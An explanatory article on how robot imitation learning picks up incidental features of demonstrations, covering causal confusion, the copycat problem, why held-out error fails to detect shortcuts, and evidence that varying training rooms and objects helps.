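# Learning which features of a demonstrated task are essential from varied examples

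## What a demonstration shows and what it leaves open

Imitation learning, or learning from demonstration, is a way of teaching a machine a task by demonstrating it. A person steers a robot arm through the job a few dozen times while cameras and joint sensors record, and a learning algorithm turns the recordings into a controller. Roboticists favour the method for jobs that people do easily but would struggle to write as a program, such as folding a towel or pouring water. Researchers have also applied it to driving and medical decisions. All these uses share the difficulty that a recording captures everything in front of the camera, when only part of it affected what the person did.

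### A cup that always stands beside a bowl

*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) describes a person teaching a robot arm to make coffee. The first step is to pick up a cup from the kitchen counter. The cup starts in a different place each time, but in every demonstration a bowl stands just to its left. The person is reaching for the cup and ignoring the bowl, but nothing in the recordings shows this. If the gap between the two is always 10 cm, all four rules in the table below reproduce every recorded reach. They produce different reaches only when someone rearranges the counter.

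| Rule | The bowl slides 30 cm further left | Someone removes the bowl | A sugar box takes the cup's place and the cup is across the counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach for the cup | Grasps the cup | Grasps the cup | Grasps the cup |
| Reach for the spot 10 cm right of the bowl | Misses by 30 cm | Has no target | Grasps the sugar box |
| Reach for the nearest object to the right of the bowl | Grasps the cup | Has no target | Grasps the sugar box |
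| Reach halfway between the cup and the spot 10 cm right of the bowl | Misses by 15 cm | Has no target | Closes on empty counter |

Robots can learn the wrong rules in practice. When Dai and colleagues used existing imitation methods to train a robot on the coffee task, it sometimes learned to track the bowl and could not make coffee once the bowl was gone.

A demonstration is a recorded performance of a task, stored as a sequence of observations (camera images, joint angles) and the action the demonstrator took at each. A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions. The standard way to get a policy from demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which uses ordinary supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action from the observation. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes training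 as minimising the average of −log π(a | o) over the recorded pairs of observation o and action a, where π(a | o) is the probability the policy gives to action a after observation o. This quantity does not include the demonstrator's reasons. Any policy that makes the recorded actions probable on the recorded observations scores well, including all four rules.

A one-dimensional version shows how many rules fit the demonstrations. Let the counter be a line, with the cup at c and the bowl at b, and let the policy compute its target as w₁·c + w₂·(b + 10). The demonstrator's weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, but b + 10 equals c in every demonstration, so any two weights that add to 1 fit the data perfectly. If someone shifts only the bowl by a distance δ, the reach misses by w₂·δ.

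Dai and colleagues prove the general case for linear policies. Stack the inputs from all demonstrations into a matrix M, and let W* be the demonstrator's true weights. If the inputs are linearly dependent, there are non-zero matrices V for which MV = 0, so W* + V gives the same actions as W* on every demonstration. Further demonstrations with the bowl in its usual place add rows to M, but MV is still zero, so the set of solutions doesn't shrink. Dai and colleagues state this for any non-zero correlation, which is too strong because the argument requires exact linear dependence. In the noiseless linear case, a single demonstration with the bowl out of place forces w₂ to zero.

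Neural networks can learn an incidental feature of their training examples instead of the essential one. In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) describes an image classifier trained to tell cows from camels, with most of the cows on grass, most of the camels on sand and a few exceptions of each. The network reached zero training error by sorting green pictures from beige ones and memorising the exceptions, but it then misclassified every new cow on a beach. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis, describes a similar failure on a real robot. The arm had to pull a book from a shelf horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top, and each motion was more common with one background colour. Against the white background that usually went with horizontal pulls, the policy often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top,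 which brought that book down, and it succeeded in 44% of trials. Rebalancing the training data raised the success rate to 84%.

Inferring the demonstrator's goal instead of the actions does not help either. Some methods learn a reward function, a score that the demonstrator is presumably trying to maximise, but as *Masked IRL* (2025) points out, many reward functions can explain the same demonstration. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example similar to the cup and bowl, with a laptop and a cup on a table. When trained only on corrections to the robot's motion, none of the models learned that the relevant feature was closeness to the laptop. They all treated the area where the laptop and the cup had started out as the relevant feature instead. When the training data included moving the laptop away, one model learned roughly the right feature.

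### Essential and nuisance features

An essential feature is one on which the right action depends, or which every acceptable performance must preserve. A nuisance feature can change without changing the right action or making the performance unacceptable. D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Just More Demos*, write the observation as

o = g(x, η),

where x is the task state (here the positions of the cup and the gripper), η collects the nuisance (the bowl, the lighting, the colour of the counter), and g is whatever process turns the two into an image. If a*(o) is the action the demonstrator would take on seeing o, then η is a nuisance when

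a*(g(x, η)) = a*(g(x, η′))

for every task state x and any two settings η and η′. Moving the bowl is then a task-preserving change, one that should leave the action as it was. Moving the cup is a task-altering change, and the action should follow it. A good policy has to get both right. An arm that never moves satisfies the equation perfectly.

Policies cloned from demonstrations can easily fail when the surroundings change. D'urso and colleagues tested two policies in simulation, first in clean scenes and then with only the lighting, surfaces and clutter changed. Average success fell from 96% to 30% for one policy and from 90% to 32% for the other.

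Whether a feature belongs to x or η depends on the task, and sometimes on the moment. If the bowl stands between the gripper and the cup, it is an obstacle and the gripper must reach around it. If the task is to put the cup in the bowl, the bowl's position is as essential as the cup's. D'urso and colleagues make the same point about shadows, which are irrelevant in one state but in another may show how an object is lying. So no fixed list of nuisances will work for every task. A method that discards all colour information, for example, will fail when someone wants the red cup.

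Demonstrations often come from several training environments, meaning settings that each have their own distribution of features, such as one kitchen with the bowl on the left and another with it on the right. *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2023) assumes that the demonstrator's policy depends only on a state x common to all the environments, while the nuisance part η may differ from one to the next. If x and η are not independent in the pooled data, the nuisance carries information about the action. This association is a spurious correlation, and a policy that relies on it has learned a shortcut.

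Training in more than one environment does not stop a policy from relying on an irrelevant feature if each environment pairs one such feature with one task. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) took π0, a large pretrained policy that acts on images and a written instruction, and trained it further on two instructions, each with demonstrations filmed from a different camera position. When they gave the second instruction with the first camera position, the robot carried out the first task. The camera position had predicted the right action throughout training, so the policy did not need the instruction.

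### Which performances count as the same task

Lopez-Paz cites the philosopher Bas van Fraassen for the idea that isolating the essential features of a problem is equivalent to defining the transformations that leave it essentially the same. For a demonstrated task, this means defining the intended equivalence class, which contains all the performances that the demonstrator would accept as doing the same task, across the situations where it applies. The definition has to cover both situations and movements.

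A demonstration leaves open which observations call for the same action. Reinforcement learning treats a similar question formally through state abstractions, which group states together. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) recounts a ranking of these abstractions from finest to coarsest, in which the coarsest groups all states that share an optimal action. For the coffee robot, that abstraction would group all images with the cup and gripper in the same positions, wherever the bowl stood.

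Several different movements may work equally well in the same situation. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a cup that one person grasps by the handle and another by the rim. A policy that averages the two grasps can produce one that fails. Policies trained to minimise squared error do this because, as Datres and colleagues note, their best prediction is the mean of the demonstrated actions. A set A*(o) of acceptable actions therefore has to replace the single right action a*(o), and the condition on nuisances becomes that this set stays the same when η changes.

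How much this matters depends on the task. *Physical AI* cites an insertion task with a 1 mm tolerance, in which a policy that could represent separate options succeeded 83.3% of the time, compared with 6.7% for squared-error regression. But Datres and colleagues found few such choices in the standard simulated benchmarks, where plain regression remained competitive.

Variation among demonstrations offers some evidence about which movements are free. In *Shades of Success*, Genua, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) line up 30 simulated demonstrations of a task by stage and measure how much the objects' relative positions and angles vary at each stage. They treat a direction as constrained if the demonstrations agree closely, as in the alignment of a peg with its hole, and as free if the demonstrations vary widely, as in the rotation of a cube placed on a target. This method recovered the constraints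 with 94% accuracy across seven tasks. But scripted planners produced the demonstrations, and Genua and colleagues had deliberately varied the free parts of the motion.

A human teacher gives no such guarantee. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, imagine someone carrying coffee past a laptop at varying distances because keeping the cup upright takes all their attention. The distance matters to them, but the variation looks like indifference. The opposite error is just as easy to make. If a person always takes the handle out of habit, their demonstrations show no variation in grip, so using the handle looks required.

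Most methods for dealing with nuisance features are designed to identify when the action should stay the same as the situation changes. They don't address how many other actions would also have worked.

### Why held-out error cannot tell the rules apart

The usual way to check a trained model is to measure its error on data held out from training. For a policy, this means comparing its predictions with the demonstrator's actions on held-out demonstrations. The check detects a network that has only memorised its examples. It can't distinguish the four rules in the cup-and-bowl example, because the held-out demonstrations come from the same counter, with the bowl in the same place, and all four rules predict them perfectly. If two policies agree on every observation that the training conditions can produce, they have the same average error on any sample from those conditions. A larger held-out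 set would estimate that shared error more precisely but still couldn't distinguish the policies.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed how common such ties are. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with equally strong held-out scores. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and the analysis of health records, they found that models that differed only in their random seed could score alike on held-out data but differently on tests for a particular weakness. A good held-out score is evidence only of performance on more data of the same kind.

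A policy can also have lower held-out error than another and still perform worse. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) trained two policies to play the video game Pong. One received the ordinary screen as input, and the other received the screen with the previous action printed on it. The second had lower held-out error but played worse. Causal confusion here means that an imitator relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action without causing it. The paper also reproduces older driving results with the same pattern. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out actions better than one without them (perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 0.834 against 0.989), but when driving it scored 145 against 269 for distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

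The newest measurements on a real robot show a starker mismatch between held-out error and success, though for a partly different reason. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, compared held-out error with the results of 930 trials of four kinds of policy on a cheap arm that had to pick out a green ball. The policy with the lowest held-out error succeeded in 3 of 110 trials. In 96% of those trials, the arm never left its resting position. Held-out demonstrations cannot contain this failure because the demonstrator always moved. For another of the policies, held-out error predicted success well in the trials where the arm did start. Cowling's result is a good reason to test policies on the robot rather than rely on held-out error, but it is not evidence that these policies had learned shortcuts.

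To separate the rules, a test has to break the correlation. D'Amour and colleagues describe contrastive evaluations, which change one thing about an input and check whether the output changes as it should. If the bowl is moved and the same counter is photographed again, the cup rule and the bowl rule produce different reaches. But the demonstrations don't provide what someone needs to build this test, which is a suspicion that the system may be relying on the bowl and the knowledge that moving the bowl should not change the reach.

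### Four sources of the missing information

The simplest remedy is to vary the situations in which people demonstrate, so that the bowl appears in many places or is absent. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports that the diversity of environments and objects mattered far more than the number of demonstrations. Invariance methods train on several environments and keep only the relationships that hold in all of them. This is similar in spirit to Lopez-Paz's argument that we should judge a statement's truth by its stability under relevant changes, not by its probability in one body of data. Intervention means setting features to chosen values and observing the result, which de Haan and colleagues do either by consulting the expert about selected states or by running candidate policies and comparing their rewards. The last remedy is to ask the demonstrator.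 The robot of Merker and colleagues names the feature it is uncertain about and requests new demonstrations that attend to it, while Dai and colleagues have the teacher point out the relevant objects from the start.

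## How imitation learners mistake a side effect for a cause

Some nuisance features, such as the position of the bowl on the counter, don't depend on how well the arm reaches. Others depend on the demonstrator's actions and, once a policy takes over, on the policy's actions instead. A policy that relies on a feature of this second kind can fail even if nobody has rearranged anything.

### The brake light

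The standard example is a thought experiment by de Haan and colleagues. Two neural networks learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. Network A receives images of the windscreen and the dashboard, and network B receives the same images with the dashboard blacked out. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both networks reach a low training error, but only B drives well. A has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

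Suppose that the camera takes ten frames a second, that the light in each frame shows whether the brake was on one frame earlier, and that the driver makes one five-second stop in a minute of driving. The rule "brake if the light is on" gives the wrong action in only 2 of the 600 frames, when the driver first presses the brake and when they release it. But a car that follows this rule starts with the light off, so it never brakes.

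In the cup-and-bowl example, the competing rules fitted the demonstrations equally well, but here the brake-light rule fits slightly worse. It fails on the first frame of every stop, when the driver is already braking for a pedestrian but the light is still off. Such frames are rare in the recordings, so training that minimises average error gives them little weight.

### Why the light and the action go together

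De Haan and colleagues explain the failure with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects. Let A be the driver's current action, and let Z stand for the previous observation and the previous action together. For the car, the graph contains two chains:

Z → pedestrian ahead → A

Z → brake light

The brake light and A are correlated in the demonstrations because both depend on Z, even though no arrow runs from the light to A. If the driver was braking for a pedestrian a tenth of a second ago, the light is now on, and the pedestrian is probably still there, so the driver is still braking. Statisticians call a variable like Z, which influences two others, a confounder.

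When the imitator drives, the arrows stay the same, but the previous action in Z is now the imitator's. If it has just failed to brake, the light is off and the pedestrian is still in the road. In the demonstrations, that combination occurs only at the start of a stop. The pedestrian is still as good a guide to the right action as before, but the light now shows only what the imitator has just done.

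Causal inference separates observing a value from setting it. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a farmer who wants to know how a lawn sprinkler affects the slipperiness of a pavement. The season influences both the sprinkler and the rain, so rainfall differs between days when the sprinkler runs and days when it doesn't. If the farmer turns the sprinkler on by hand, the season no longer affects whether it runs. We write p(s | d) for the probability of s when someone observes d, and p(s | do(d)) for the probability when someone sets d. In the car, p(brake | light on) is close to 1, but p(brake | do(light on)) is the driver's usual rate of braking, since switching on the bulb would not make anyone brake. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a model that predicts the demonstrator's action A correctly for every such setting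 of the features must have the right arrows into A.

Statistics on the recordings alone may not reveal which features cause the action. One common test is whether a feature still carries information about the action once the past is known. De Haan and colleagues tried it on a simple control task with two features that caused the action and one nuisance feature. Taken alone, the causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the action, and the nuisance carried 0.654. Given the past, the causes carried only 0.013 and 0.019 bits, and the nuisance 0.027, so the test would wrongly rule out all three as causes. It fails because the task is deterministic. The previous state and action already determine the current state, so the current state adds no information.

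### The 2019 experiments and a repeat with human players

To test whether causal confusion happens in practice, de Haan and colleagues made two versions of each of five simulated tasks: MountainCar (an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley), Hopper (a one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. Agents trained by reinforcement learning supplied the demonstrations. In the confounded version, the observation included the expert's previous action as a nuisance feature, either as an extra number at an unmarked position or as a symbol printed on the game screen. In the original version, random noise replaced the extra number, and the game screen had no symbol. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise identical.

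The confounded learners had at least as much useful information as the others but performed worse. In five runs at each of a range of dataset sizes, policies trained on the original observations approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew. Policies that also saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to approach that reward or never did. Held-out error did not reveal this difference, since it was close to zero for both. In Pong, printing the previous action lowered the learner's error, which suggests that the learner had not fully worked out the expert's action from the screen, because otherwise the printout could not have helped.

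These experiments are now seven years old, but a recent repeat with human demonstrators found the same effect. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games and trained behavioural cloning models with and without the previous action printed on the screen. They trained eight models per game and tested each with 100 random seeds. The average score was lower with the printed action in all 15 games, by a median of about 26%. In Qbert it fell from 8,646 to 3,597 and in DemonAttack from 734 to 263. In Freeway it hardly changed (22.4 to 22.1), perhaps because a player there holds the joystick forward most of the time, so repeating the last action is nearly always right. The paper's remedy uses records of where the players were looking.

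### Driving with a record of past positions

De Haan and colleagues cite driving results from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019) as evidence from a realistic setting. The driving took place in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, and the expert was the game's own navigation system. Wang and colleagues collected 2.5 million frames, disturbing the expert's steering every 30 seconds so that the data would include recoveries from mistakes. Their network received the view from the front of the car and an overhead plan of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. In some versions, the plan also showed where the car had recently been.

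They tested each policy at eight places that were not in its training data, with ten runs of about ten minutes of game time at each. If the car got stuck for 30 seconds, the game's driver intervened.

| Overhead plan | Past positions shown | Held-out perplexity | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with the car | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |
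| Turns with the car | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| North always up | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 | 2.46 |
| North always up | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 | 6.60 |

The mismatch between prediction and driving appears with both kinds of plan. De Haan and colleagues reproduce the first two rows and call them strong evidence of causal confusion. Wang and colleagues had a simpler explanation, that behavioural cloning tends to overfit the expert's data.

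The experiment can't show which of them is right, because nobody measured whether the car was repeating its previous actions. In the same study, when Wang and colleagues added a coarse road map to the plan that turns with the car, interventions rose to 2.99 per 100 m, about as many as with past positions, although held-out perplexity got slightly worse (1.010). A map doesn't reveal the previous action, so some of the harm from past positions may have come simply from giving the network more to process.

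### The copycat problem

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) showed that the problem de Haan and colleagues found also arises with ordinary camera images, which don't have the driver's last action printed on them. A single image often leaves out things that matter, such as how fast the car in front is moving, and the natural fix is to give the policy the last few images as well. But two successive images also reveal what the demonstrator just did. If the demonstrator's actions change slowly, the policy can score well by working out the previous action and repeating it. Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem. In their example of a car waiting at a red light, a policy that repeats the previous action mispredicts the demonstrator only in the frame when the light turns green, but when it drives the car itself, it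 never sets off.

They looked for the problem in six simulated robots, using policies that saw two successive sets of joint positions but no velocities. For each robot, they trained a small network to predict the next action from the previous nine actions alone, first on the expert's runs and then on the cloned policy's. The clone's actions were easier to predict for all six robots. The network's error was about 3 times as large on the expert's actions as on the clone's for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, and nearly 40 times as large for Humanoid. The more predictable a robot's clone was relative to the expert, the less reward it tended to earn relative to the expert. Some HalfCheetah policies never moved from their starting position.

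In five of the six tasks, though, the policy with two observations still earned more reward than the policy with one, because a single set of joint positions does not show velocity. The harm from copying has to be weighed against this benefit.

### Removing the previous action

As a remedy, Wen and colleagues propose training the policy so that it can't use the previous action as a shortcut. They split the policy into an encoder E, which turns the observations into a list of numbers e, and a decoder F, which turns e into an action. They train a separate network D, the adversary, to recover the previous action from e, and they train the encoder to make that difficult.

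Hiding the previous action completely would go too far. It usually resembles the current action, so an encoder that removed every trace of it would also remove much of what the decoder needs. Wen and colleagues therefore give the adversary the correct current action aₜ as well. In simplified form, E and F minimise, and D maximises,

error(F(e), aₜ) + λ·K − α·error(D(e, aₜ), aₜ₋₁).

The first term is ordinary behavioural cloning. K penalises the total information in e, and λ and α set the strength of the two additions. Since the adversary D already has the current action, the encoder only needs to remove information about the previous action that the current one doesn't reveal. For example, when the light turns green, the current action is to accelerate. An encoding that still recorded "was braking" would help D, so training discourages the encoder from keeping it.

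The method raised the average reward over plain cloning with history in all six tasks, though by very different amounts:

| Task | Plain cloning with history | With the remedy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Walker2d | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Humanoid | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |

On Hopper, a version with the adversary but without the penalty K had about ten times the held-out error of plain cloning, but more than twice its reward.

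The adversary can only remove a feature that someone has chosen for it to predict. Wen and colleagues knew beforehand that the previous action was the nuisance, and could read it from the demonstrations. An engineer using the method on the coffee task would have to know already that the bowl's position doesn't matter and choose it as the feature to hide. The method therefore enforces a judgement about what is essential, but someone has to make that judgement first. The gains were also limited to policies that received joint positions. Wen and colleagues report that the improvement with camera images was not yet significant.

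### Whether the failure is causal

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) agree that cloned policies come to depend on previous actions, but they reject the causal diagnosis. They argue that a confounder misleads a learner when it is hidden, and that nothing was hidden in the experiments of de Haan and colleagues. If the learner observes every relevant variable, then p(a | s) and p(a | do(s)) are equal for the complete observation s.

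This is consistent with the brake-light calculation, which concerned the light on its own. Once the observation also includes the pedestrian, it makes no difference whether the light went off naturally or someone switched it off, because the driver brakes either way. A learner with the right probabilities for every complete observation would therefore drive well. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a corresponding theorem that behavioural cloning can match the expert if there is no unobserved confounding and the policy's inputs include all the observed variables that directly influence the expert's actions. It also gives a driving example in which there is unobserved confounding and cloning performs worse than the expert.

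Spencer and colleagues attribute the failures to too little data, or to models that cannot represent the expert's policy, made worse by feedback. A small mistake changes the next observation, which may be one the expert rarely met, where the policy is more likely to make another mistake. This difference between the inputs in training and in use is called covariate shift. Suppose a policy errs with probability ε on the expert's observations, a run lasts T steps, and each step carries a penalty of at most 1. The policy's expected total penalty can then exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. If the policy could learn from the expert's answers in the situations its own actions lead to, the excess would grow only in proportion to Tε. For a run of 100 steps and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, T²ε is 10 and Tε is 0.1.

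They also tested plain cloning on common control benchmarks, with 25 expert runs per task. Its scores were close to the expert's on most of them, including MountainCar (−107.8 against −99.6) and Hopper (3,258 against 3,554). These scores are weak evidence against causal confusion, because the tasks did not include the printed action. More relevantly, Spencer and colleagues used better optimisation and different models to repeat earlier experiments in which cloning had failed, including those of de Haan and colleagues, and report reasonable results.

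On the narrow question, Spencer and colleagues have the better argument. The brake-light recordings contain frames that expose the shortcut, and a learner with enough of those frames could reject it. The 2019 results fit this, since some of the confounded policies caught up when they had more demonstrations. But the argument holds only if the demonstrations cover every relevant combination of features. If the light always matched the driver's action in the recordings, the learner would be in the coffee robot's position, and more recordings of the same kind would not help. Spencer and colleagues also accept that a learner would perform poorly even with unlimited data if the cause were hidden from it. One example would be a driver who brakes for a siren that the camera can't record.

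### What current robot policies do with history

Not all newer policies copy their previous action. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) repeated the predictability test on three simulated manipulation tasks. Policies trained by regression again produced actions that were easier to predict from the previous action than the expert's were. But in diffusion policies, which refine random noise into a short sequence of actions, the link between successive actions was 10 to 100 times weaker than in the demonstrations. These policies still got worse when given a longer history.

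Torne and colleagues therefore do the opposite of what Wen and colleagues did in 2020. They train the policy to predict its past actions as well as its future ones, so that it keeps the information Wen and colleagues tried to remove. On four real-robot tasks that require memory, this policy averaged 70% success, compared with 15% for a policy without history. Whether the previous action hurts learning appears to depend on the kind of policy as well as the task.

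*BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct recent measurement on real robots. A two-armed robot had to search six drawers for a key, put exactly two handfuls of marshmallows in a bowl, swap the mug in a coffee machine, and take apart and reassemble a stacking puzzle. One policy received only the current images, another also received past images at regular intervals, and a third received images of a few key past moments, such as the opening of a drawer. A model that answers questions about images picked out these moments.

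| Task | Current images only | Regular history | Key moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer search | 11.1% | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| Marshmallows | 40.0% | 25.0% | 65.0% |
| Mug replacement | 0.0% | 5.0% | 60.0% |
| Stacking puzzle | 6.5% | 21.0% | 56.0% |
| Average | 14.4% | 12.8% | 53.6% |

The gap between the first two averages is too small to show that history hurt performance overall. But regular history did not improve the average, even though all four tasks require memory. The failures also looked like replayed demonstrations. In the marshmallow task, the policy with regular history sometimes made the motion of dropping a handful when its gripper was empty.

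Sobol Mark and colleagues attribute the problem to coverage, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length and demonstrations include only a few of them. To test this, they used a simulated task in which a robot enters a password, and explicitly trained the policy's image encoder to track the information the task requires, which is how many buttons the robot has pressed. Accuracy on new expert runs improved, but on the policy's own runs it fell from 86% to 18%, and success fell from 56% to 19%. So the policy can learn to extract an essential feature from the expert's histories and still lose track of it in the histories that its own mistakes produce.

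Larger datasets seem to help. Yue, Salia and colleagues (*Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, 2026) trained policies for 3D video games on more than 8,300 hours of human play and report that scaling up makes cloned policies more causal. In the mug task, Sobol Mark and colleagues found that extra demonstrations at first made the policy with regular history worse, probably because they introduced more varied behaviour. With enough demonstrations, that policy matched the one that saw only key moments.

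## The case for varying the training situations

One way to expose a shortcut is to move the bowl, change kitchens or shift the camera, collect demonstrations in which the shortcut gives the wrong action, and then train the policy as usual.

### Why variation could be enough

In the one-dimensional version of the coffee task, the policy aims at w₁·c + w₂·(b + 10), where c is the position of the cup and b that of the bowl. Suppose the bowl now strays from its usual place by a distance d that differs between demonstrations, so that b + 10 = c + d. The reach misses the cup by (w₁ + w₂ − 1)·c + w₂·d. If c and d vary independently around zero, the average squared miss is

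(w₁ + w₂ − 1)²·Var(c) + w₂²·Var(d).

Both terms are zero only when w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Behavioural cloning with squared error will therefore learn to use the cup and ignore the bowl, although nobody has told the learner that the bowl is irrelevant.

Varying the training situations is attractive mainly because nobody has to know which features are irrelevant. The adversary used by Wen and colleagues could only remove a feature that someone had chosen beforehand. But a person who records the task in thirty kitchens changes the lighting, the clutter and the colour of the counter together, along with features they would never have thought to list. If every nuisance feature varies enough, every shortcut produces errors on the training data, which ordinary training penalises.

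How much variation is enough depends on how often the feature varies as well as how far. Suppose the bowl is 30 cm out of place in one demonstration in a hundred. A policy that follows the bowl then has an average squared miss of 9 cm², the same as a policy that is always 3 cm off. Training penalises the shortcut only weakly, and a large network may memorise the few exceptions, as the cow-and-camel classifier did. If a feature never varies, relying on it produces no training error, however many kitchens the demonstrations include.

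### Thirty-two rooms

Lin and colleagues tested the idea in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, using over 40,000 demonstrations and more than 15,000 trials on a real robot. People recorded the demonstrations with a hand-held gripper fitted with a camera, so they didn't have to move a robot from room to room. The two main tasks were pouring (pick up a bottle, tip it over a mug and put it on a red coaster) and placing a computer mouse on its pad, facing forward.

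Lin and colleagues ran three experiments for each task. They varied the objects in a single room, then the rooms with a single set of objects, and then both together, with a different set of objects in each room. Each experiment went up to 32 objects, rooms or pairs, with 120 demonstrations of each. They tested every policy in 40 trials with objects or rooms it had not seen in training. Testers who did not know which policy was running scored each stage of a trial from 0 to 3, and Lin and colleagues rescaled the totals so that a perfect score was 1.

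The gap between the score and 1 shrank roughly as a power law, β·n^(−α), where n is the number of training objects, rooms or pairs. The last column of the table follows from the exponent, since doubling n multiplies the gap by 2^(−α).

| Task | What varied | Score, n = 1 | Score, n = 8 | Score, n = 32 | Fitted gap | Cut in gap per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pouring | Objects | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.825·n^(−0.703) | 39% |
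| Pouring | Rooms | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 1.180·n^(−0.844) | 44% |
| Pouring | Both | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 1.068·n^(−0.579) | 33% |
| Mouse | Objects | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.826·n^(−0.697) | 38% |
| Mouse | Rooms | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.827·n^(−0.466) | 28% |
| Mouse | Both | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 1.263·n^(−0.683) | 38% |

Each curve has only six points, and the formula assumes that the gap can shrink to zero. Lin and colleagues use the formula to predict that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task in new rooms with new objects would take 1,191 pairs. The same calculation for pouring gives about 3,200. Nobody had tested either figure when the paper was published, and I would not base a budget on them.

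More rooms also meant more demonstrations, so the table alone can't show that variety was responsible. But the raw scores allow a comparison with the total held at about 450 demonstrations. When the number of room-and-object pairs increased from 4 to 32, with far fewer demonstrations of each, the pouring score rose from 0.59 to 0.77 and the mouse score from 0.39 to 0.85.

Adding demonstrations without adding variety soon stopped helping. With four sets of objects in each of 16 rooms, the pouring score was 0.48 with 64 demonstrations, 0.76 with 200 and 0.73 with 6,400. With 8, 16 and 32 room-object pairs, performance levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per pair, or 400, 800 and 1,600 in total. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend collecting about 50 demonstrations in each of as many rooms as possible, with a new object in each.

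They tried this recipe on two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected the data for both in one afternoon. In eight unseen rooms with unseen objects, the success rates were 87.5% and 90%, close to the 85% for pouring and 92.5% for the mouse task. These averages are based on five trials per room, and performance was weaker in some rooms. In one, pouring succeeded in only two of five attempts.

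### What else the recipe needed

The policies needed pretraining as well as variety. They began with an image network that had already learned from a large collection of other pictures. When Lin and colleagues adjusted this network to the task using the varied pouring demonstrations, the score was 0.90. Training the same network from scratch on those demonstrations gave 0.03, and using the pretrained network without adjusting it gave 0.00. So the 32 rooms were enough for a pretrained network to learn which features mattered for pouring, but far from enough for a network to learn general visual features from scratch.

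The collectors also varied the essential features within every room. They randomized the positions of the bottle and mug and the starting position of the gripper, so the room did not help predict where to reach. If the bottle had always stood on the left in one kitchen and on the right in another, a policy could have used the kitchen's appearance to choose a side.

The red coaster, however, was about 10 cm to the right of the mug in all 32 rooms. A policy that put the bottle down 10 cm to the right of the mug, without looking for the coaster, would have done well in all of them. It would also have done well in the test rooms if the coaster was in the same position relative to the mug.

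### Later scaling results

The clearest later result comes from *π0.5* (2025), which describes a policy for two-armed household robots on wheels that follow written commands such as "place the dishes in the sink". Its developers trained versions on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, using the same number of distinct samples for each version. Performance in mock homes that were not in the training data generally improved with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes.

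This result also depended on other data, as it did with the pretrained image network in the pouring task. The training mix included recordings from other robots, in many settings and on many tasks. Performance was much worse when the developers left these recordings out, whether they trained directly on the 104 locations or on the test homes themselves. The result in the test homes suggests that the robot learned more from the other data than how to ignore the unfamiliar details of a new kitchen.

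Variety brought a similar benefit to a simulated prosthetic hand, but success leveled off at a lower rate. In *Simulation-Driven Imitation Learning for Biosignals-Free Shared-Autonomy Prosthetic Grasping* (2026), success on unseen objects rose from 27% to 42% as the number of training objects went from 10 to 100, with little further gain after about 75. Varying rooms and objects together produced larger gains than varying either alone.

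The finding that more demonstrations add little does not always hold. In *WorldToken* (2026), success rose by 33 to 39 percentage points as the training set grew nearly sixtyfold. The paper suggests that the extra recordings may have covered more arrangements of the scene and objects, in which case the larger set helped partly because it was more varied.

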